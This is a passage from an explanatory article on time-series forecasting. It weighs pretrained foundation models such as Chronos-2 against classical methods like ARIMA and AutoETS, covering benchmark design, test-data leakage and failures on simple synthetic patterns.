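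Hyndman describes statistical models as cheap and fast, but Shchur and colleagues found that Chronos-2 was also faster, taking 0.8 seconds per 100 series, compared with 20 seconds for ARIMA and 147 for the combination. The difference in cost is less clear because Chronos-2 ran on a GPU and the statistical models ran on CPUs.

Some of Bergmeir's concerns still apply to fev-bench. To save time, Shchur and colleagues gave the statistical models only the last 1,000 observations and capped the season length at 200 steps. Chronos-2 could use 8,192 observations. A daily cycle in five-minute data has 288 steps, so the statistical models could not use it. Thirteen of the 100 tasks have data every minute or every five minutes. In at most four other tasks, the combination ran out of time and received the seasonal naive forecast's score.

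These limits are too small to explain the whole gap. Even if the combination's loss were halved on all 13 tasks, the loss of Chronos-2 would still be 27% lower overall.

AutoETS had slightly positive skill for point forecasts but −26.8% for quantiles, so its intervals must have been very poor on some tasks. A forecaster could keep the AutoETS point forecasts and add resampled past errors to them, or use the conformal intervals that StatsForecast offers. Either change might make AutoETS a much stronger baseline.

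The mix of tasks also slightly favours the foundation models. When Shchur and colleagues gave each group of frequencies equal weight, which increases the influence of monthly, quarterly and yearly data, the combination's win rate rose from 45.5% to 52.7%. The skill of Chronos-2 fell from 47.3% to 44.1% but was still the highest of any model.

Tuning matters for neural networks too. Aksu and colleagues extensively tuned each network they trained. At long horizons, one of these, PatchTST, had a CRPS 56% below the seasonal naive forecast's, while the best pretrained model was 50% below. On fev-bench, PatchTST did worse than all the pretrained models, but Shchur and colleagues describe tuning only their tree-based methods. Newer pretrained models and less tuning of PatchTST could both have contributed to its lower ranking.

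The developers of these benchmarks also develop some of the competing models. Amazon researchers created both fev-bench and Chronos-2, and Salesforce researchers created both GIFT-Eval and Moirai. TS-Arena, from Paderborn University, also ranked Chronos-2 first in 2025, though without a clear lead over TiRex. But the only classical methods it includes are four simple rules, so its results don't address Bergmeir's criticism.

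Hyndman advises organisations to test models on their own data by forecasting repeatedly from successive points in the past, and to include running costs in the comparison. Shchur and colleagues caution that models may perform differently on specialised tasks.

### Test data in the training data

If a pretrained model's training data include the test period of a series, a good score may reflect memorization. Leakage can also be indirect. If a model is trained on a city's bus passenger counts and tested on metro counts from the same months, the bus data contain information about holidays and disruptions that a real forecaster could not have had.

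Hyndman cites a 2025 study which found that only 6% of 401 datasets used across 22 foundation models had never appeared in any model's training data. This is a serious problem for comparing all 22 models on the same data. But a dataset counts as leaked if even one model trained on it, so the figure does not mean that a typical model trained on 94% of its test data.

GIFT-Eval supplies a training collection that does not overlap with its test data. For TimesFM-3, Google used this collection and removed the datasets that overlap with fev-bench. Neither step rules out indirect leakage.

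fev-bench relies on developers to report any overlap between their models' training data and its tasks. It replaces a model's result on an affected task with that of Chronos-Bolt, an older model that trained on none of the tasks. TimesFM-2.5 had overlap on 10% of tasks and Moirai-2.0 on 28%. Removing Moirai-2.0 and the ten tasks with overlap for any other model did not change the order of the main models, and the skill of TimesFM-2.5 rose from 42.2% to 43.0%. Reported leakage therefore has little effect on this ranking, but unreported leakage could still matter.

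Live benchmarks prevent leakage more directly. TS-Arena made the 2025 forecasts on its first leaderboard retrospectively, but it included each model only from its release date, so the model could not have been trained on the outcomes. Chronos-Bolt, released in 2024, was included for almost all of the year. Its average scaled error was 26% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's, and leakage cannot explain the difference. Chronos-2 was included only from October, so its average error covers different weeks and is not comparable with the baseline's.

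*LiveHouse-TS* (2026) proposes another live benchmark for the same reason. Shchur and colleagues see such benchmarks as a complement to fixed datasets, because developers improving a model cannot wait months for each result.

### Failures on simple patterns

In October 2026, Ghoroghchian and colleagues published SimpleTimeBench, a set of artificial tests made from 28 kinds of series, including straight lines, sine waves, exponential growth and random walks. Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto underestimated exponential growth, and their forecasts were often biased towards the historical mean. Chronos-2 was the best of the three and forecast many of the patterns well. Ghoroghchian and colleagues did not test TimesFM-3.

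The models' most striking failure was in using leading indicators. Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave them a second series, an exact copy of the target shifted to show its future values early, so a forecaster could have just copied it. On random walks, this second series reduced Chronos-2's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times the error of repeating the last value.

Further training helped more when it targeted one problem at a time. Training Chronos-2 on exponential series improved its forecasts of such series by more than 50% on several measures, and training it on leading indicators reduced its errors by 17% to 24%. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues trained it on the whole set, the typical improvement was under 5%. They suspect a limit in the network's design, but say that longer or different training might help.

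Another test used real water levels from two points on the Delaware River, about 100 miles apart, where changes upstream arrive downstream roughly 14 hours later. The test compared Chronos-2 with DLinear, a model with only 840 parameters, trained for a few minutes on this task.

| Scaled absolute error | Without upstream data | With upstream data |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 7.16 | 6.74 |
| DLinear | 8.82 | 6.69 |

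DLinear improved by 24% with the upstream data and Chronos-2 by only 6%, but their final errors were almost the same because Chronos-2 forecast better from past values alone. Chronos-2 also needed no training on the river.

This is compatible with the large gains from covariates on fev-bench, because many of those tasks provide future covariate values, such as planned promotions, for the forecast dates. For the river, a model has only past upstream levels and must estimate the delay.
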